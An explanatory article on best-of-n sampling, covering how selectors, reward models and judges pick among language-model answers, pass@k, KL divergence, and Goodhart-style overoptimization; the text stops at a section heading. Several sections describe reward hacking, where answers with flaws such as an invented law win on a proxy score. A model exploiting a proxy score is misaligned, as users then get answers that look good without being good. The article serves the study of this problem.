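# Choosing among AI model outputs when no answer can be checked: best-of-n sampling and length

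## The problem of choosing without an answer key

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a selection rule scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. This works very well when a program can check the answers, because only one of the n has to be good. But people also ask for many things that no program can check, such as a letter to a landlord, an opinion on a job offer, or a short story. The selection rule then has to rely on a stand-in for quality, such as a learned score or the length of the text.

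### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different draw early in an answer can lead two runs on the same prompt to recommend opposite things.

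A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. If the model gives token i a raw score ℓ, sampling at temperature T picks that token with probability proportional to exp(ℓ/T). Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, yet the same prompt often produces different text on a shared server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load, which affects how many requests the hardware handles together. That number changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly shifts the results. Users also can't always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that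 sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026.

The reference model supplies the samples, and the selector is the rule that picks among them. True quality is how good an answer is by the standard that matters. It isn't available to the selector, which relies instead on a proxy score, a computable number that rises, at least mostly, with true quality. The score usually comes from a reward model. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers, have people or another AI mark the better one in each pair, and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher number. Another source is a judge, a language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two, which needs no extra training for the task.

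### Four answers to one question

Other selectors don't need a second model. Some keep the shortest answer, or the longest. Others keep the answer that agrees most with the other samples, which for a maths problem means choosing the most common final number. A selector can also use the reference model's own confidence, such as the average probability it gave to the tokens it wrote.

These rules can disagree completely. Take the prompt "My neighbour's dog barks every morning at six. What should I do?" and four samples, with made-up numbers for each. Agreement is an answer's average similarity in meaning to the other three, on a scale from 0 to 1.

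| Answer | Words | Reward-model score | Agreement | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wear earplugs until seven. | 4 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| B. Talk to your neighbour. They may be out at six and not know the dog barks. | 16 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| C. Note the times for a week, then show your neighbour the list and suggest an earlier walk. If nothing changes in a month, call the council. | 26 | 3.4 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
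| D. I'm sorry to hear that. Barking can be frustrating, and every situation is different. | 14 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

Keep the shortest and the advice is to wear earplugs. Agreement favours B, because C also involves talking to the dog's owner. Confidence picks D, which is useless, but it consists of stock phrases and a language model finds stock phrases easy to predict. The reward model prefers C, and so would a rule that keeps the longest. (Reward models and judges often lean towards long answers, so a high score for C might reflect its advice or merely its length.)

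True quality depends on who is asking. Someone with an exam tomorrow may want A, while someone who has already had two friendly chats with the neighbour wants C.

### What anyone can check

Much of the evidence on selectors comes from tasks quite unlike the barking dog example, so it matters a great deal whether a task has a right answer and who can see it.

Some outputs can be checked automatically. A programmer can run unit tests on code, and a proof assistant such as Lean can verify a formal proof. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks of this kind, says the checking program must be almost certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. It advises rejecting tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". A program can also count the words in an essay, but the count doesn't show whether the essay is good. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components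 of Preference* (2026) therefore classes length as a "surface" statistic, separate from properties that a procedure can certify, such as whether code compiles.

A real checker makes it possible to test an answer before giving it, and the benefit is large. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for five problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. A single program per problem earned 76.99 points in total. When the model wrote 15 programs per problem and chose the best by reading them, the total rose to 93.39. Choosing by test scores instead raised it to 184.74. Human contestants get feedback on their submissions, but the model had none when it chose by reading. The last figure is therefore a ceiling for the model's choice, which fell 91.35 points short of it.

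A checker's value falls quickly as it makes more errors. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model answered each grade-school maths question 32 times, and 20.9% of individual samples were right. A perfect checker raised accuracy to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of its verdicts at random cut that to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. On a hard question where only one sample in 32 is right, a checker that errs 10% of the time will usually pass that sample, along with about three wrong ones. A checker that looked only at the answer's format scored 21.3%, no better than picking at random, although format correlates weakly with correctness. Using fewer samples limits the harm from wrong acceptances. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that they reduce accuracy by at most the number of samples times the rate at which the checker accepts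 wrong answers. With five samples and a 1% rate, the loss is at most five percentage points.

In other cases a right answer exists but the selector can't see it, as when someone asks a model a hard maths question because they don't know the answer. Researchers simulate this by hiding known answers from the selector and marking its picks afterwards. They can then measure how often the selector picked a right answer and how often at least one candidate was right. They can't measure whether the same rates hold on questions for which nobody has an answer key, which may well be harder. It also matters whether checking an answer is easier than producing it. A filled-in Sudoku grid is easy to check, but an obscure painter's birth year is hard to check unless one already knows it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that tasks fall into two clusters, and that in one of them checking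 an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing essays and fiction, have no single correct answer. Nobody can verify that a selector found the best of the four replies about the dog, but researchers can test whether readers prefer its pick to a random sample, how often those readers agree with each other, or whether a judge reverses its verdict when two answers swap places. These results are more sensitive to how the test is run than a count of correct answers is. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that the wording of the prompt, the order of comparison and the way of combining verdicts can all change the scores.

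Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes similar distinctions but bases them on how far the prompt determines the output. Some tasks would have a definite answer if the model had more context, such as a diagnosis that depends on another medical test. For others, including creative writing and open-ended advice, no amount of context would be enough, because part of what makes an answer correct is subjective and has no fixed value. The barking dog example involves both problems. Whether the asker has already talked to the neighbour is missing information that a follow-up question would supply, while how blunt good advice should be is a matter of taste. Majumdar counts a contest maths problem as fully verifiable because the problem statement fixes the answer, but a selector still has to choose without having that answer.

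### Having a good answer and picking it

The standard measure of what a pool contains is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample on a given question is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each sample independently has probability p = 0.2 of being correct, ten samples contain a correct answer about 89% of the time. To estimate this chance for k samples from data, researchers usually draw N samples, with N larger than k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(N−c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of k-sample subsets that include at least one correct answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), for example, uses N = 256.

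Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting a model's average success rate into the pass@k formula overstates pass@k whenever questions differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, a model always solves 20% of the questions and never solves the rest. Its pass@10 is 20%, but the formula gives 89% from its average success rate of 20%. The underlying issue is coverage, meaning how likely the reference model is to produce good answers at all, because a selector can only return an answer that is in the pool.

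Pass@k depends only on the pool of answers, so no selector can exceed it. The generation-verification gap is the difference between pass@k and the accuracy of the answers a selector returns. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (first posted in June 2025), Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by drawing 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The questions came from four benchmarks with known answers, including MATH500 (competition maths) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

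| Rule for choosing | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote over 100 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Pass@100 (ceiling) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The reward model in the third row ranked first on a public leaderboard. On MATH500, using it to choose among 100 samples scored 0.2 points higher than taking the first sample, while a perfect choice would have gained more than 20 points. Choosing by the average score of the ten best reward models did even worse, at 69.1% over the four benchmarks.

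The ceiling somewhat overstates how good the pool is. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and on a question with four options, random guessing would almost certainly produce the right letter at least once in 100 tries. Some of the 91.9% therefore comes from lucky guesses, which no selector could be expected to recognise. MATH500 isn't multiple choice, and the gap there is just as plain.

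Weaver, a method proposed by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, closes most of the gap by combining 33 reward models and judges. It turns each one's scores into yes-or-no votes and discards the graders that look uninformative. Then it estimates the accuracy of each remaining grader, almost without an answer key. It assumes that the graders make their mistakes independently among correct answers, and likewise among incorrect ones. How often two graders both vote yes then depends only on their separate accuracies and the overall share of correct answers. Weaver counts how often the graders agree and estimates the share from a small labelled sample (1% of the questions, so five or ten of them). With enough pairs of graders, it can solve for the accuracies. It weights the votes accordingly and returns the answer most likely to be correct.

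The independence assumption is surely false to some degree. The researchers found that extra graders helped less and less, because graders share biases on hard questions. Still, 87.7% against 72.7% is a big difference from the same pool, which suggests that much of the gap came from how people were using weak graders.

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers to each of 186 recent competition problems, using Qwen3.6 and three reasoning settings of gpt-oss-20b, and had Qwen3.6 grade every answer without seeing the key. On 8% to 16% of the problems, depending on the generator, the pool contained a correct answer but one was not picked. In a separate test on 120 contest problems with an older Qwen model, picking by average token log-probability (one version of the confidence rule) lowered accuracy from 75.56% with one sample to 65.83% with 80.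 Drawing more samples can also widen the gap. On a difficult set of geometry problems, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a gap of about 22 percentage points with 8 samples and 31 with 16, because the chance of having a right answer in the pool rose faster than the chance of the selector picking one.

All of these measurements require each answer to be either correct or incorrect. Weaver's equations also depend on this, because a grader's accuracy is how well it detects that hidden correctness. The four replies about the dog are neither correct nor incorrect, so they have no pass@4. A researcher can substitute human raters' verdicts and compute a gap from those, but the ceiling then depends on the raters, and a panel of light sleepers would produce a different one.

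## How much selection pressure best-of-n applies

The strength of best-of-n selection can be calculated even for open-ended answers, such as the four replies about the barking dog. When every answer gets a different score, the calculation requires little more than the number of samples, and the result is the same no matter how well the score measures quality. Whether the selected answers are better depends on the errors in the score, especially near the top of its range.

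### How far the pick moves from the reference model

Draw n answers for the selector and one extra answer for comparison. All n + 1 come from the same model, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The extra answer beats the selector's pick only if it has the highest score of all, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). The pick therefore wins with probability

n/(n + 1).

The answer picked by best-of-n beats a fresh sample on the selector's own score 80% of the time with four samples and 98.5% of the time with 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate can't be higher than this, and that ties make it lower. If the selector keeps the longest of 64 answers, its pick is longer than a fresh sample 98.5% of the time, but the pick may be no better.

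As n grows, win rates soon get so close to 100% that they are hard to tell apart, so researchers usually measure selection pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is based on the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is the natural logarithm of this ratio, averaged over all the answers best-of-n might return. A divergence of zero means that selection has changed nothing. The unit is the nat, and each extra nat multiplies the typical ratio by about 2.7.

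The formula takes three steps. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. A fresh sample is equally likely to land at any rank. The pick has a rank below u only if all n samples do, which has probability u^n, so the density of the pick's rank is n·u^(n−1). A fresh sample's density is 1 everywhere, so best-of-n makes an answer at rank u exactly n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this ratio is

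KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n over the picks.

| Samples | Pick beats a fresh sample on the score | KL divergence | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 nats | 1.9 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 nats | 6.3 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 nats | 24 |

Divergence grows by just under 0.7 nats each time n doubles. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used up to 60,000 samples per prompt, which gives a divergence of only about 10 nats.

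The ratio n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n, so choosing from 64 samples makes an answer at most 64 times as likely, but it makes an answer in the middle of the ranking about 10^17 times less likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound for the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the selected ones. That bound is n − 1 − log n, or about 59 nats at n = 64.

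Researchers long treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the score prefers one of them. Best-of-n can at most double the preferred output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues also found the formula clearly too high at about 20 samples for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", because most of the samples are the same answer and drawing more adds nothing to choose from.

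They also prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 64 is below 0.00001 nats. Letters, essays and long pieces of advice rarely come out word for word the same twice, so the formula is nearly exact for them if their scores also differ. But a judge that grades from 1 to 10 will give many answers the same score. If half of all answers get a 10 and the selector breaks ties at random, no answer can become more than twice as likely.

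KL divergence works well for comparing best-of-n at different values of n, but poorly for comparing it with other methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to raise its scores, produced far more divergence than best-of-n for similar results. Some changes to a model's outputs, such as certain turns of phrase, add divergence without affecting the reward model's score.

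### Random error in the score

To see how selection affects quality, suppose that the quality of answers follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one answer in 44 then has quality above 2. Let each answer's score equal its quality plus an independent error with the same distribution.

The variances of quality and error add, so the score has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. Multiplying by √2 gives average winning scores of 1.46, 2.50 and 3.31.

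Each winning score reflects both quality and luck. Gao and colleagues prove that when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality rises linearly with the score. Quality's share of any gain in score equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score, which is one half here. The chosen output's expected quality is therefore about 0.73, 1.25 and 1.66. The other half of the gain is noise, but in this case drawing more samples never lowers expected quality.

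A noisier score means that the same gain takes many more samples. If the score's error were three times as spread out as quality, 64 samples would raise expected quality to only 0.74, about what four samples achieve in the example above.

This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which is usually put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is the mildest of the four forms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). With any imperfect score, choosing a high score also means choosing a large gap between score and quality, so the winner is predictably worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. A user who knows how noisy the score is can correct for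 the exaggeration, and should still take the answer with the highest score.

### A rare flaw that scores well

Now suppose that one reply in 100 about the barking dog cites a noise law that doesn't exist, and that the reward model gives legal detail so much weight that such a reply always gets the top score. These replies have a quality of −2, and the other 99% are the same as before.

The selector avoids the flaw only if none of the n samples has it, which has probability 0.99^n. In that case it is choosing among n ordinary answers, exactly as in the first example. So

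expected quality = 0.99^n × (quality in the first example) + (1 − 0.99^n) × (−2).

| Samples | Quality with noise alone | Chance of picking the flaw | Quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 47% | −0.08 |

Quality peaks at about 0.80 with 11 samples. Beyond about 60 samples, the pick is worse on average than a single answer chosen at random. With 300 samples, the selector picks an invented law 95% of the time.

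These numbers use rounded averages for the normal maximum and assume that flawed answers are all equally bad, equally common on every prompt, and always chosen over sound ones. In practice, a reward model that only tended to prefer the flaw would choose it less often, and some prompts would lead to far more invented laws than others.

An ordinary test of the reward model would barely reveal the problem. In the first example, the better of two random answers gets the higher score 75% of the time. Adding the flaw lowers that to about 74%, because few random pairs contain a flawed answer. A rare error at the top of the score range can still make selection favor worse answers, whereas random noise only makes selection less effective.

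Manheim and Garrabrant call this second pattern extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. They say this can happen because someone fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, where its mistakes were small, or because the relationship really changes at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Manheim and Garrabrant's other two forms are causal, where someone changes the measure directly, and adversarial, where another party games it. Plain best-of-n does neither, since it only chooses among answers the model has already written. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

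A single formula covers both examples. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at rank u. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected quality of the pick as

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

which averages Q using the density derived earlier. With noise alone, Q rises all the way to the top. With the invented law, it rises until the 99th percentile and then drops to −2. At n = 64, about half of the picks come from above the 99th percentile, so that last 1% of answers counts for as much as all the rest.

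Gui and colleagues also show that if a flaw of this kind affects only the top fraction δ of answers, it changes expected quality by at most nδ times the difference between the best and worst possible quality. A flaw in the top 1% therefore has little effect at n = 4 but can have a large one as n approaches 100. A flaw in the top 0.01% could go undetected in tests with a few hundred samples.

Gui and colleagues prove that as n grows, expected quality changes direction no more often than Q does. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that it changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong. Suppose quality is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 again up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Expected quality is then 0.49 for one sample, 0.90 for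 four, 0.08 for 300 and almost exactly 1 for 100,000, so it changes direction twice. Stopping when quality starts to fall is safe only if Q has a single peak.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the invented-law example, the errors that raised scores were all in bad answers. Selection can also fail when error is unrelated to quality, if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution isn't.

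Suppose an answer has a score of 10. If its quality is 2, the error must be 8, and if its quality is 0, the error must be 10. Under a standard normal distribution, an error of 8 is about 66 million times as likely as an error of 10, so the high score is overwhelming evidence of quality. If the error's density instead falls as 1/x⁴, a power law, an error of 8 is only 2.4 times as likely as an error of 10. For a score of 100, the same two qualities imply errors of 98 and 100, and the ratio drops to 1.08. Such a score carries almost no information about quality, so choosing the answer with that score is much like choosing at random.

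Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem about keeping only answers that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of those answers returns to the reference model's average, under four conditions:

- Quality has a finite average.
- The error is independent of quality.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When two such errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it.
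- Very high quality is sufficiently rarer than very large error. In symbols, t^p × P(quality > t)/P(error > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

They call it catastrophic Goodhart when the score can rise without limit while quality ends up no better than before selection. But they also prove that if the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

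Kwa and colleagues then simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. In most runs, they set the standard deviation of quality to twice that of the error, so quality accounted for 80% of the variance in ordinary scores. With normal error, quality kept rising as the number of samples grew. With heavy-tailed lognormal or Student t errors, it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried, and in five of them the decline began at around 100 to 1,000 samples. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never noticeably improved quality.

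Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case, assuming that quality has an upper limit and the error is independent. With normal error, the pick approaches the best possible quality. With Laplace error, the intermediate case, its tail is exactly exponential and quality levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed error, the pick falls back to average quality, though this can take a very large number of samples. In their simulations of up to 512 samples, quality clearly declined under the Student t errors with the heaviest tails but not under the one with the lightest, although in theory it must eventually fall there too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds only a very weak effect for normal error, but shows that power-law error can make the score and the goal negatively correlated, so that raising the score does harm.

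A limit on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem for methods that train the model. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some models achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by very occasionally producing an answer with an extremely high score. Best-of-n can't do this, because it never makes an answer more than n times as likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Their result covers some heavy tails but not power laws. It also limits only the score, so quality can still fall while the score slowly rises.

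It isn't clear that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B, a medium-sized reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Yet Gao and colleagues had already seen quality fall under strong selection. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on quality, which violates the independence assumption behind their hopeful result.

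The assumption matters even if the score is right on average at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, scores for answers with quality between −1 and 1 have normally distributed error with variance 4, and all other answers are scored perfectly. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, because an error of 6 is far more common than a true quality of 6. Gui and colleagues prove that if the noise is normal but largest on the worst answers, extreme scores come mostly from bad answers, and with enough samples the chosen answer is worse than a random one. In one of their simulations, this kind of noise made quality fall even though the score ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

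On real data, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. This is reassuring about the other four tasks at this number of samples, but they warn against assuming that a rising curve keeps rising beyond the number of samples tested.

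For advice or essays, someone would have to read the answers, and what they find depends on which ones they read. In the invented-law example, a rater who read 50 random replies would have a 60% chance of seeing no invented law. If best-of-n had picked each of the 50 replies from 64 samples, the rater would find about 24 replies with an invented law.

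## What happens to quality as reward-model selection gets stronger

Quality can rise and then fall as a reward model chooses from more samples, as in the invented-law example. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which a larger model judged quality in place of human readers. Larger reward models and more preference data reduce the problem, and some recent experiments with strong selectors show no clear fall.

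### A large model in place of people

Measuring how quality changes as n rises from one to thousands takes a huge number of judgements, because each increase in n changes the average only slightly. Human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which they called the gold model, as their standard of quality.

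A language model wrote pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each small model then chose the best of n new answers, and the gold model scored that answer. The small model's score is the proxy score, and the gold model's score counts as true quality.

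As n grew, the average gold score rose and then fell. It closely followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold score over a random sample and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β differ from one reward model to another. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The slope is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

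With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gain there is one standard deviation. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain is still 0.95 at 1,000 samples and doesn't return to zero until about 24 million. If β were half as large, the peak gain would be twice as high and would come at about 24 million samples. So a modest reduction in β can move the point where quality starts to fall far beyond any number of samples a user would pay for.

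Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for it than fitting a curve afterwards would have been. They also found that α and β change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the size of the reward model, and that β shrinks as the reward model grows.

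"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the two constants to the kinds of Goodhart's law described earlier. It attributes the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to random noise, and β mostly to extremal errors, which occur on answers unlike those the reward model learned from. This interpretation is plausible but imprecise, because the paper found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

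A larger reference model gave better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The reward model and its training data mattered more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

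### What a gold model can't show

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small reward model picked "A sponge", the standard answer. With 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, and with 30,000 it picked one about potholes. The gold model, which was the experiment's standard for quality, scored the sponge 0.48, the tornado −0.34 and the pothole 0.55. It therefore ranked the pothole answer highest, though almost anyone who knows the riddle would disagree.

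A single prompt can't test the average curve, and Gao and colleagues point out that individual prompts are much less regular. But the riddle does show that a gold model is only a proxy for people. The experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and the gold model that labelled its training data, but not the gap between those labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that merely looks right. If an invented noise law fools them, a gold model trained on their choices may reward it too, and the experiment would record an improvement.

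The small models and the gold model had the same basic design, and Gao and colleagues warn that the errors of different reward models may be correlated. When both models overrate the same flaw, such as excessive length, the gold score keeps rising as real quality falls. Quality as judged by human readers could therefore start to decline at a smaller n than the gold curve suggests.

The gold model always labels the same pair the same way, whereas people disagree with each other and with themselves. It is hard to say how that would move the peak. For essays and advice, I would trust the curve's general shape but not the value of n at which it peaks.

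### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence in nats. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit.

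The formula comes from a simple model in which the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. In that model, a selector with divergence K can't raise average quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations, however good its score is. The limit from data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best of 2M normal draws averages at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, so nobody can expect to do better using those comparisons alone. The full version replaces M with pM, where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

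More data therefore raises the limit, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only 41% if we ignore p.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that its chosen answers reached at any n.

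For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. For the larger reward models, the curve explained 97% to 99%. When the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, the figure dropped to around 95% or 96%.

This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model, and it fit slightly better than the square root when labels were noisy. The square root fit clearly better only for the larger reward models trained on clean labels.

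Both formulas start with √K growth, since the d in Gao's αd term is the square root of the divergence. Gao's curve then turns down, while the newer formula levels off once K exceeds log M. They differ because Gao's curve follows one actual reward model past its peak, while the newer formula gives the best result that a certain amount of data can support. To show that a selector can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues assume an ideal score, equal to each answer's expected quality given the data. Selecting harder on such a score can never lower expected quality, so a fall is impossible in their theory. Their main test couldn't show a fall either, because it used only the peaks. Measuring how much quality is lost by drawing too many samples still requires a curve like Gao's.

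Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow in step with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n with many samples, the divergence is close to log n − 1, so their recommendation means increasing n in proportion to M. It can't be used to calculate a value for n, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

Their prompts came from a public site where people compare chatbots, but only eight of the 128 test prompts were labeled creative writing, compared with 43 for coding. They also leave tests with human preferences to future work. The evidence that the formula applies to essays and stories therefore comes from very few prompts, scored by another gold model.

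### Judges choosing among ten answers

Researchers don't need a gold model when a program or an answer key can mark the result. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested judges mostly on such tasks, in a benchmark called JETTS. Their results show how much the value of selection depends on the task, but not what happens as selection gets stronger, because they kept n at 10.

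Each set of ten contained nine sampled answers and one greedy answer, meaning one written at temperature 0. In the better of two grading methods, the judge compared every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the answer with the most wins became the pick. Zhou and colleagues then calculated the judge's helpfulness,

h = (judge's result − greedy result) / (perfect result − greedy result).

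A judge that always picks the best available answer scores 1. A judge whose picks are only as good as the greedy answer scores 0, and one whose picks are worse gets a negative score.

The table shows results for answers written by Llama 3.1 70B. The judge is SFR-Judge 70B and the reward model is a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork.

| Task | Greedy answer | Reward model's pick | Judge's pick | Perfect pick | Judge's helpfulness |
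|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 43.8% | 50.0% | 51.8% | 68.4% | 0.33 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 45.4% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 62.6% | −0.16 |
| Chat requests (AlpacaEval) | 35.5% | 45.1% | 46.9% | 61.9% | 0.43 |
| Instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 84.3% | 81.9% | 83.0% | 92.4% | −0.16 |

The wider results were similar. Averaged over the models that wrote the answers, nearly all ten judges helped most with following instructions (the last two rows combined) and less with maths. They mostly made results worse on code. Over all tasks, the best judge had a helpfulness score of 0.18 and the best reward model 0.11. Picking at random scored −0.19 because a greedy answer is usually better than a sampled one.

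A judge with a negative score can still do slightly better than chance. On BigCodeBench, the judge chose a correct answer 42.6% of the time, while an average answer from the pool was right 41.9% of the time. But the pool included the greedy answer, and always choosing it would have been more accurate than the judge, which made 90 comparisons per question.

On maths, judges about a tenth of the size of the model they were judging had negative helpfulness on average. Having the judge give each answer a mark from 1 to 5 needs less compute, but it also worked less well. Judges often gave several answers the top mark, and some gave it to all ten, so the choice among those answers was random.

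The AlpacaEval gain is the best result in the table but also the least certain. GPT-4 Turbo scores each answer by comparing it with one of its own, and it may share preferences with the judge that chose the answer. Length doesn't explain the gain, because a length-corrected version of the score rose from 36.9% to 46.9%, but another shared preference might, such as one for a confident tone. On IFEval, where a program scores the answers, no grading method helped on average. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer judges are probably better at code.

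### Choosing actions instead of answers

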